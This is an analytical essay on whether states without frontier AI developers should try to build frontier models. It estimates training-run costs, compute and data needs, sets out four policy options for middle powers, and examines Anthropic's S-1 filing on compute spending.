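# Should states without frontier AI developers stay out of the frontier race? The cost of pre-training and the case for abstaining

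## Frontier models and the states that do not build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable in the world at a given date. In late 2026, only companies in the United States and China build such models. Users in other countries rent access to them, download those that developers publish, or use weaker models. Governments in those countries keep asking whether they should try to build their own frontier model, and the usual answer is that they cannot afford to.

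### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model writes both chatbot answers and computer code this way.

The calculation runs through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter, or weight. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

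Pre-training is the first and largest stage. Developers gather text, mostly from the internet, filter it, and run trillions of tokens of it through the network. At every position the network predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. After enough repetitions the network has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, because these help it predict text. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but is a poor assistant.

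Post-training turns a base model into a usable one. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. The scores may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers who start late can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is cheap, but it requires the stronger model to exist already, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward.

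Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it can happen somewhere other than where the model was trained. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run it. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and users send requests over the internet, so they can lose access overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users in June 2026 after the American government demanded licences for foreign access.

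Engineers measure the computation that goes into training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates a similar figure for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026. Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, and for these the formula includes only the active parameters.

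The chips that do this work are mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of operations in parallel. A cluster is a set of them, often thousands, wired together to work on one model. For a sense of scale, Mistral Large 4, which the Paris company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has one trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the training took roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs; Mistral gives the number as 3,800. A chip of that generation can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, so 3,800 of them could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ in sixty days. Real runs reach only part of that peak, called the utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40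 per cent utilisation, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twice that if Mistral used faster, less precise arithmetic.

The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 older H100 chips. That is about seventy times the computing power of Mistral's cluster, though developers seldom use a whole site for one training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* roughly estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

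### Who builds frontier models

In March 2026 the top tier of models came from four American companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) and two Chinese ones (Alibaba and DeepSeek), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI joined them with Kimi K3, which outranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in one evaluator's test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

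China trails the United States. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the five developers with the most computing power in late 2025, all of them American. China therefore counts as a frontier state only if "among the most capable" allows for a lag of some months. Most writers on the subject allow such a lag, but doing so makes the French case harder to decide than it first looks.

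Mistral, based in Paris, and Cohere, based in Toronto, both train general-purpose models from scratch. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A state counts as hosting a frontier developer only if a developer headquartered there had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates of compute. By those estimates, neither Mistral nor Cohere had crossed it, and the paper classes France and Canada as boundary cases on the non-frontier side.

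Compute is a rough guide to this. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, used 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is under the line, though it labels the figure speculative. Its estimates for Chinese models, all of them older than Kimi K3, run from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵. On these numbers alone, China would be grouped with France below the line. The line is also fixed, while the frontier keeps advancing. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025, and on current trends around thirty models would have done so by the start of 2027. A French company could therefore pass 10²⁶ next year without getting any closer to the leaders.

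Capability is the better test, and Mistral does better on it than its compute would suggest. Mistral Large 4 came out after the twenty-jurisdiction study's cut-off. In a blind comparison that Mistral commissioned, professional annotators gave the model's code an average of 3.74 out of 5, against 3.59 for Kimi K3 and 4.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Developers choose which tests they publish, and Mistral claims only to match the best open models, not the best closed ones. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) says the company is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. It seems fair to leave France out of the frontier group for now, but if China is included because of Kimi K3, France misses out by a thin margin.

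Canada is an easier case to judge on capability, though the question of nationality is odder. According to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026), the Canadian government took a stake in Cohere in October 2026 in return for a promise that the company would stay Canadian. Cohere has also signed an agreement with the German developer Aleph Alpha that provides for headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Public ownership does not make a developer's models stronger, though it may decide who controls the developer.

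A non-frontier state is one that hosts no developer of frontier models, which in practice means every state except the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same division, using the terms "producer" and "dependent" states. They report that the two producers control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

Non-frontier states with more room for manoeuvre than others are usually called middle powers. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht applied the term to most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues extend it to Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, because they care about influence over how companies deploy AI and how governments regulate it, and wealth is a poor measure of that influence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*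 (2026) uses it for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence AI. Under that definition no middle power can compete, whatever it spends, so an empirical claim becomes true by definition. It is more useful to leave the question open and define a middle power as a non-frontier state with enough wealth, skill or supply-chain importance to bargain over its access to AI. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, is a middle power in this sense, while many poorer states are not.

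### Four options

The first option is to compete alone, as South Korea has tried to do. The state funds one or more national developers to train models at close to the leaders' scale, and keeps funding them because a frontier model stays at the frontier for only months. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Several states can also pool their chips, researchers, data and money in one project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes such a project for what it calls bridge powers. Another essay, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, presents pooling as a "third path" for countries that want neither to rely on American or Chinese systems nor to fall behind. Partners in such a project face problems that a national programme does not, such as agreeing on where to put the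 chips and who may use the finished model.

A state that builds below the frontier trains smaller models from scratch, or adapts open-weight ones, for its own languages, public services or security agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples include Sarvam, a family of government-supported models for Indian languages. They write that "a determined state can always build last year's model". They use an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which means that an eighth of the original compute is enough after two years.

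The last option is to import and adapt. The state and its companies buy access to closed models, run foreign open-weight models on domestic servers, or do both, and put their own effort into applying them. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends contracts with several suppliers, so that no single supplier can cut a country off. Chatham House describes a narrower version in which a country commits to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access.

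How worthwhile it is to import models depends partly on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Measured in time, the gap looks small. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. But time may be the wrong measure. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that even small differences in capability can be decisive in national security and in markets where a slight lead compounds. Control also matters. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models much better for a middle power than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, but warns that it is still a form of dependence.

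States can mix these options. Leicht's import plan includes modest domestic models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes pooling whatever needs scale and leaving each country in control of its own applications. Governments tend to call all of these options "sovereign AI", but the term can mean that a state can build AI without another state's permission, that it can run AI without that permission, or only that it can govern how AI is used. For example, a ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers has sovereignty in running the model but not in building it.

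### From "cannot" to "should not"

Many analysts believe that non-frontier states cannot compete. Chatham House judges that no middle power can feasibly match the scale and spending of the American and Chinese efforts, and Woodward and Rogoyski see no third state credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Even if they are right, concluding that such states should not try requires another premise.

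A little notation shows where. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt reaches the frontier, *F* the value of getting there, *R* the value of what a failed attempt leaves behind (trained engineers, a cluster, a decent second-rank model, perhaps a stronger hand in negotiations) and *C* the cost. Let *B* be the net benefit of the best other use of the same money and people. The state has reason to try if

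*p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *R* − *C* > *B*

The expense of training raises *C* and lowers *p*, but it does not directly affect *F*, *R* or *B*. Even if *p* is zero, the inequality can hold if *R* − *C* is greater than *B*. That may be rare, but we cannot tell whether it ever happens from the price of a training run. We would need to know what failed attempts leave behind.

Careful opponents of racing supply the missing premise, with arguments that can be checked against cases. Woodward and Rogoyski make a claim about *B*: they argue that for states with little existing capability, an attempt would divert scarce resources from investments with far higher security returns. Leicht regards model-building as a low-margin, winner-takes-all part of the industry in which most entrants would get little for their money.

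*B* is high while imports are good and secure, but it falls if a supplier cuts them off, which could change the answer. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that European governments paid for their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis. Leicht reasons similarly about AI. He prefers a bargain with the United States, but in Tom Reed's summary of his position, a frontier model built by allied middle powers becomes the only true hedge if that bargain fails. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht complains that people who understand how hard building one would be avoid discussing it at all. He thinks the attempt can deserve a plan even if it is extremely difficult.

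A rich state with a good chance of success might still decline to compete because it can import what it needs cheaply and safely, or because it believes that one more competitor would make the race more dangerous for everyone. Being unable to compete is therefore separate from having reason not to, and either can be true of a state without the other.

A government that never attempts a frontier model can still train a model of 10²⁴ FLOP for its own languages, run open-weight models on its own machines, and employ people who know how to test what it imports. Of the four options, only competing alone and pooling resources for a joint frontier model count as entering the race. The question is therefore whether a non-frontier state, alone or with partners, should try to train models that rank among the world's most capable, given what else it could do with the same money, people and time.

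## What one frontier training run costs

The term *C* in that inequality starts with the price of a training run, which outsiders can estimate with a short calculation. A developer uses up chip time by the hour, whether it rents the chips or wears out its own. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore convert operations into chip-hours and multiply by the price of an hour:

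cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. If a developer keeps the parameter and token counts secret, analysts estimate the compute from cluster size and run length.

### A worked example: Grok 4

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI used Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 35 per cent utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $0.8 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 167 days.

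Compute and peak speed are the firmer inputs. Utilisation and price vary a good deal, and the answer moves with them:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4bn | $1.9bn | $2.8bn |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.8bn | $1.1bn | $1.7bn |
| 35% | 401 million | $0.6bn | $0.8bn | $1.2bn |
| 57% | 246 million | $0.4bn | $0.5bn | $0.7bn |

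Denain and Wu assume pre-training utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour in their estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They set utilisation low because of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links between chips. A country that can buy only restricted chips may therefore pay much more for the same run, even if their listed speed is the same.

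The bottom row uses Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4, which is 246 million chip-hours and $490 million. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that many hours, the chips would have to sustain 57 per cent of their 16-bit peak, which is very high for a large run. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, 29 per cent would be enough. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute or the chip-hours may also be wrong, since Epoch AI bases both on xAI's public statements, which it calls vague.

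TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, describes reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as almost catching up with pre-training in scale. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model writes out its attempts token by token, which leaves much of each chip idle. Denain and Wu put chip utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and at 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

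If half of Grok 4's operations went to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation and the rest to pre-training at 35 per cent, the run would have taken 900 million chip-hours and cost $1.8 billion. If the two stages instead took equal chip time, it would have cost about $1.25 billion. Both results are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 246 million hours. The public evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

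### Larger and smaller runs

Grok 4 has probably lost the record by now, though no developer has published the numbers to confirm it. *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong thread, includes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The guess is based on the one to two gigawatts of computing that an AI company had in late 2025, 300 megawatts of which would run about 200,000 H100s. With 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, uses the same figure for what he thinks is probably Mythos 5. At $2 per chip-hour, the three months would cost about $0.9 billion, hardly more than the worked example for Grok 4, because the faster arithmetic offsets most of the extra compute. These figures are informed guesses, as Anthropic has not disclosed the model's training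 compute or cost.

A frontier model does not require the largest training run to date. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training. OpenAI broke the trend with GPT-5, having just released a very large model, GPT-4.5, to widespread disappointment. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost a little over $100 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour. Epoch AI puts recent frontier models at about 10²⁶ FLOP, or $160 million on the same assumptions. The 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated above for Mistral Large 4 would cost $32 million.

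The final training run for a frontier model in 2025 could cost closer to $100 million than $1 billion if the developer already knew what to train. Many rich states could pay that. Finding out what to train costs several times as much, since Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

### How much text a run needs

Compute fixes the product of parameters and tokens, but a developer still has to choose the balance between them. A larger model learns more from each token, but the same compute then covers fewer tokens. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained several hundred models of different sizes and found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built to test it.

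Training a model with *N* parameters on 20*N* tokens takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations. Setting this equal to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations gives a model of about 2 trillion parameters and a dataset of 41 trillion tokens. If only half of those operations went to pre-training, the figures fall to 1.4 trillion parameters and 29 trillion tokens. Because compute rises with the square of *N*, a run with a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the text.

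The Chinchilla rule is now mostly of historical interest. It ignores the cost of inference, so developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. It also describes dense models, which use every parameter for every token, whereas most large models today are sparse. Their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and the network activates only a few of them for each token. This lets the model store more without doing more arithmetic per token.

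Sparse models make better use of compute, but they need more text. Nesov, drawing on published experiments, reckons that a model with one-eighth of its parameters active performs like a dense model trained with three times the compute, and that its best ratio of tokens to active parameters is three times higher as well. With one-thirtieth active, both factors are about six. He uses 240 tokens per active parameter for that case, which implies 120 for the less sparse one. Applied to Grok 4's compute, the ratios give:

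| Type of model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla rule | 2.0 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| One-eighth active | 0.8 trillion | 7 trillion | 100 trillion |
| One-thirtieth active | 0.6 trillion | 18 trillion | 140 trillion |

These ratios are uncertain. A commenter on Nesov's post points to newer research in which the best ratio keeps rising with compute, so the largest models would need even more text. Nesov expects the ratio to stay roughly stable. The newer experiments used up to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's total, so neither side has evidence from near frontier scale.

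Nesov suspects that Chinese developers activate so few of their models' parameters because they lack compute for pre-training or cannot afford inference on anything larger. A non-frontier state would face the same constraints. It could save on chips by training a very sparse model, but it would then need several times as much text.

### Where the text comes from

There may not be much more text to find. Frontier developers already train on what Epoch AI calls a significant share of all the text on the internet. Nesov, estimating from outside these companies, projects that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 will need 4.5 times as much text as exists. At 240 tokens per active parameter, that model would need about 900 trillion tokens, which implies a usable stock of about 200 trillion. His projection for 2031, in which a model uses 11 times as much compute and needs 15 times as much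 text as exists, implies the same stock. A very sparse model trained with Grok 4's compute would use most of it.

Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it more than once. Nesov thinks four or five passes are plausible before repetition stops helping. He would split a shortfall evenly between making the model somewhat larger than ideal and repeating the text somewhat more. Developers also generate synthetic text with existing models, which means spending more on compute. Some companies have private data too. The commenter on Nesov's post mentions images, video and code collected from users, and nobody outside the companies knows how large these collections are. A new state laboratory would start without users, so it wouldn't have this data.

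To turn raw web pages into training data, engineers strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates, discard spam and then score what remains, often with a small model trained to recognise informative writing. A stricter filter leaves fewer tokens, but each is more useful for training. This work takes much less computing power than the training run, but it requires experienced people, and developers publish less about their filtering than about their networks.

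Licensing is a separate expense. Books, newspaper archives and scientific journals contain much of the best prose, and their owners may refuse permission or charge for it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of training costs, leaves out the price of acquiring data but lists this among the omissions that could matter. Unlike companies, governments can open their own archives, court records and public broadcasters' transcripts, and can change their copyright law. For most countries, this would add useful material about the country itself but very little to a total of 100 trillion tokens.

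The shortage is much more severe for small languages. A language with one-thousandth of the 200 trillion tokens, which is more than many languages have, would have 200 billion. Under the Chinchilla rule, that would suit a dense model of 10 billion parameters, which would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, or about $20,000 at the prices in the worked example. Four passes over the text would support 40 billion parameters and cost about $300,000. Because there is so little text, a frontier model built in a country that speaks such a language would have to learn mostly from English, Chinese and other widely written languages, as existing frontier models do. The country could give its own language more weight and do a good deal for it in post-training, but neither requires a run at the scale of Grok 4.

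### Costs since 2016

Cottier and colleagues measured how quickly training costs were rising, using models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covers 45 models, and a later version of the paper covers 41.

They estimated costs in three ways. Their preferred method adds the value the hardware lost during the run to the cost of electricity. A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider. The third covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. It requires a list of contributors, so they applied it to only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra.

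Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) by the preferred method, which is based on hardware and energy, and by 2.5 a year using rental prices. This agreement supports the trend, but the estimate for any single model could be wrong by a factor of three or four. Independent figures were available for two models. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, against estimates of $1.5 million from rental prices and $0.7 million from hardware and energy. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the project's budget and energy use imply about $1.2 million, which lies between the two estimates.

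Chips account for 44 per cent of the cost of an average final training run, the rest of the servers for 29 per cent, the network connecting them for 17 per cent and electricity for 9 per cent. Over the whole development of the four models, hardware makes up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. The number of listed contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, but staff's share of the total hardly changed because hardware spending also rose.

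A government should worry about the staff share more than its size suggests. Much of the pay is company stock, and without it the share falls to between 19 and 33 per cent. A public laboratory has no stock to offer, so it would have to pay the equivalent in salaries or recruit people who will work for less. Electricity is cheap but hard to arrange. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices it assumes. With 100,000 chips, that means drawing about 126 megawatts continuously for more than three months, and a country needs a site with that much power before it can start.

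Cottier and colleagues also forecast that if costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, up from $40 million in hardware and energy for GPT-4 in March 2023. They concluded that only the best-funded organisations could then afford such a run. They cite an earlier date from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024.

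Amodei's date was too early, at least for publicly known models. The paper's forecast has been more accurate. Its trend implies a record cost of about $310 million for July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, cost $490 million. The highest published estimate did not rise over the following year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 shows the most expensive run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, while the trend implies eighteen times.

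This could mean that spending on single runs has slowed, but secrecy is the likelier explanation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year, faster than Cottier and colleagues found. That rate is consistent with training compute growing fivefold a year while chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent, since 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4. Even at the slower rate of 2.4 times a year, a cost of $490 million in July 2025 would pass $1 billion by the middle of 2026. The guess for Mythos is also close to $1 billion before any reinforcement learning. A billion-dollar run has probably already taken place, although no published estimate confirms one.

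### Renting, owning and buying

The cost quoted for a training run depends on whether it includes the full price of the hardware or spreads that price over the hardware's useful life. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues give an amortised cost of $40 million and a hardware purchase price of $800 million.

The amortised cost depends on how fast chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value a year as better ones reach the market. Chips bought a year before a run starts are then worth 72 per cent of their original price, and a three-month run uses up a little under 8 per cent of that value. For an $800 million cluster, that comes to about $45 million, close to the estimate for GPT-4. The owner keeps the remaining value and can use the chips for the next model or for inference.

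Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average, because those prices cover the provider's power, networking, idle periods and profit. The largest developers usually own their chips or negotiate privately, so list prices overstate what they pay. The gap varies, and for Grok 4 Epoch AI estimates $490 million by both methods. DeepSeek's famously low figure is also based on rental prices, and it covers only the final run, leaving out the work that preceded it.

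Buying a data centre is by far the most expensive way to start. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the capital spread over the life of the equipment and financing included, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that this annual cost rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

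Repeating Grok 4's run would take much less than a gigawatt. Epoch AI bases these costs on Nvidia's GB200 systems, which hold 72 chips in a rack that draws about 140 kilowatts. Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At 35 per cent utilisation, about 40,000 of these chips, drawing about 77 megawatts, could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 167 days. Scaling Epoch AI's figures down in proportion, which is only roughly right for a smaller site, gives a purchase price of about $2.9 billion. The run would use up $0.3 billion of that. Renting H100s for the same work costs $0.8 billion in the worked example, partly because H100s are older and less efficient.

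The lower figure is the relevant one for the leading developers, because they have other work for their chips all year. Epoch AI's November figures include Colossus 2 in Memphis, a site owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It is twice as large as the Anthropic site mentioned earlier and has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site could work on one model at 35 per cent utilisation, it would repeat Grok 4's training run in eleven days.

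Choosing between renting and buying computing power is harder for a government starting from nothing. Renting avoids the up-front cost, but five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A state that wants its own model to reduce its dependence on American suppliers would probably have to rent from one of them to train it. If it buys instead, it still has the cluster even if the run fails, and ministries, universities and companies can use it for inference or for smaller models. This later use counts towards *R*, the value of what a failed attempt leaves behind. But at the current rate of improvement a cluster loses about a third of its value every year, so the government can recover most of the $2.9 billion only if it has other users ready when the training run ends.

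## Anthropic's accounts and the cost of staying at the frontier

Staying at the frontier means paying for repeated training runs and the research behind them, and the budget this requires grows every year. The best evidence on the size of that budget is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. American companies must file this document before they sell shares to the public.

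### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and $433 million in all of 2023, which means Anthropic now spends as much in four days as it did in 2023. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI still spends more, with about $50 billion committed to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

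Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute costs. The revenue figures below for 2023 and the third quarter of 2026 come from a newsletter post about the filing (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.01 |
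| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $0.59 |

Anthropic's compute spending has so far been lowest relative to revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue and made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 45 per cent, but compute spending rose by roughly 75 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower revenue growth to a period when Anthropic's models did less well against rivals' in practical use. Even a leading developer can lose ground within a quarter while the compute it ordered earlier is still being delivered.

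Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year in the filing. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but that figure matters little here because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose in value with the company.

These compute totals cover both developing models and serving them to customers, and the published figures separate the two only roughly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts first-half costs at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development computing and infrastructure. Together these exceed the compute total of $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay and other costs. A safer estimate is to subtract the cost of serving customers from the compute total. If the whole $2.4 billion went on compute, about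 $6.5 billion remains for development, which is 73 per cent of the total and a rate of $13 billion a year.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, a development share of 60 per cent. It based these estimates on press reports from before the filing and calls them somewhat speculative, so the apparent rise in the share may not be real. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two uses in 2025. Development therefore accounts for about half or more of both companies' large compute spending.

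### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has also committed to much larger future purchases. Press totals range from $475 billion to about $800 billion because they include different contracts. One of the lower totals comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft | Kahn |
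| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion in deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing plus deals to lease chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | Compute from all partners, including about $161 billion in five-year leases of Google's chips through Broadcom | Parekh |

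Chip leases explain much of the spread. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of lease payments separately from her total. These fall under Anthropic Direct, a scheme in which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment.

The capacity for 2028 to 2031 is less certain than the rest. Forlini describes it as signed, but Parekh's earlier post (2026), also titled *AI*, covers a draft of the filing and lists up to $150 billion as still in negotiation, probably for the same capacity. Cloud computing at $475 billion and leases at $161 billion add up to $636 billion, and the further $150 billion brings the sum to $786 billion, close to the highest press total. On this reading, Anthropic has firmly contracted for about $640 billion and may end up owing about $800 billion. Neither number is the price of a frontier model, because the money covers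 serving customers as well as development, and some contracts last two decades.

### How much goes into final runs

Most development compute does not go into the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of it. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on development compute over twelve months. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

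MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their development spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu had to estimate the spending on final runs. They took the training compute of each company's published models, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars with the cost formula used above for Grok 4. Developers pay for a model months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with the models released in the 12-month period that started one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip prices and, where a company had disclosed too little, training compute.

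MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Its training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and the middle estimate of $18 million makes up about 40 per cent of MiniMax's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2 per cent, though this is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not any hardware it owns. All three shares are measured in dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Since the data cover only three companies for about a year each, 10 to 23 per cent is a rough guide to what a new developer should expect.

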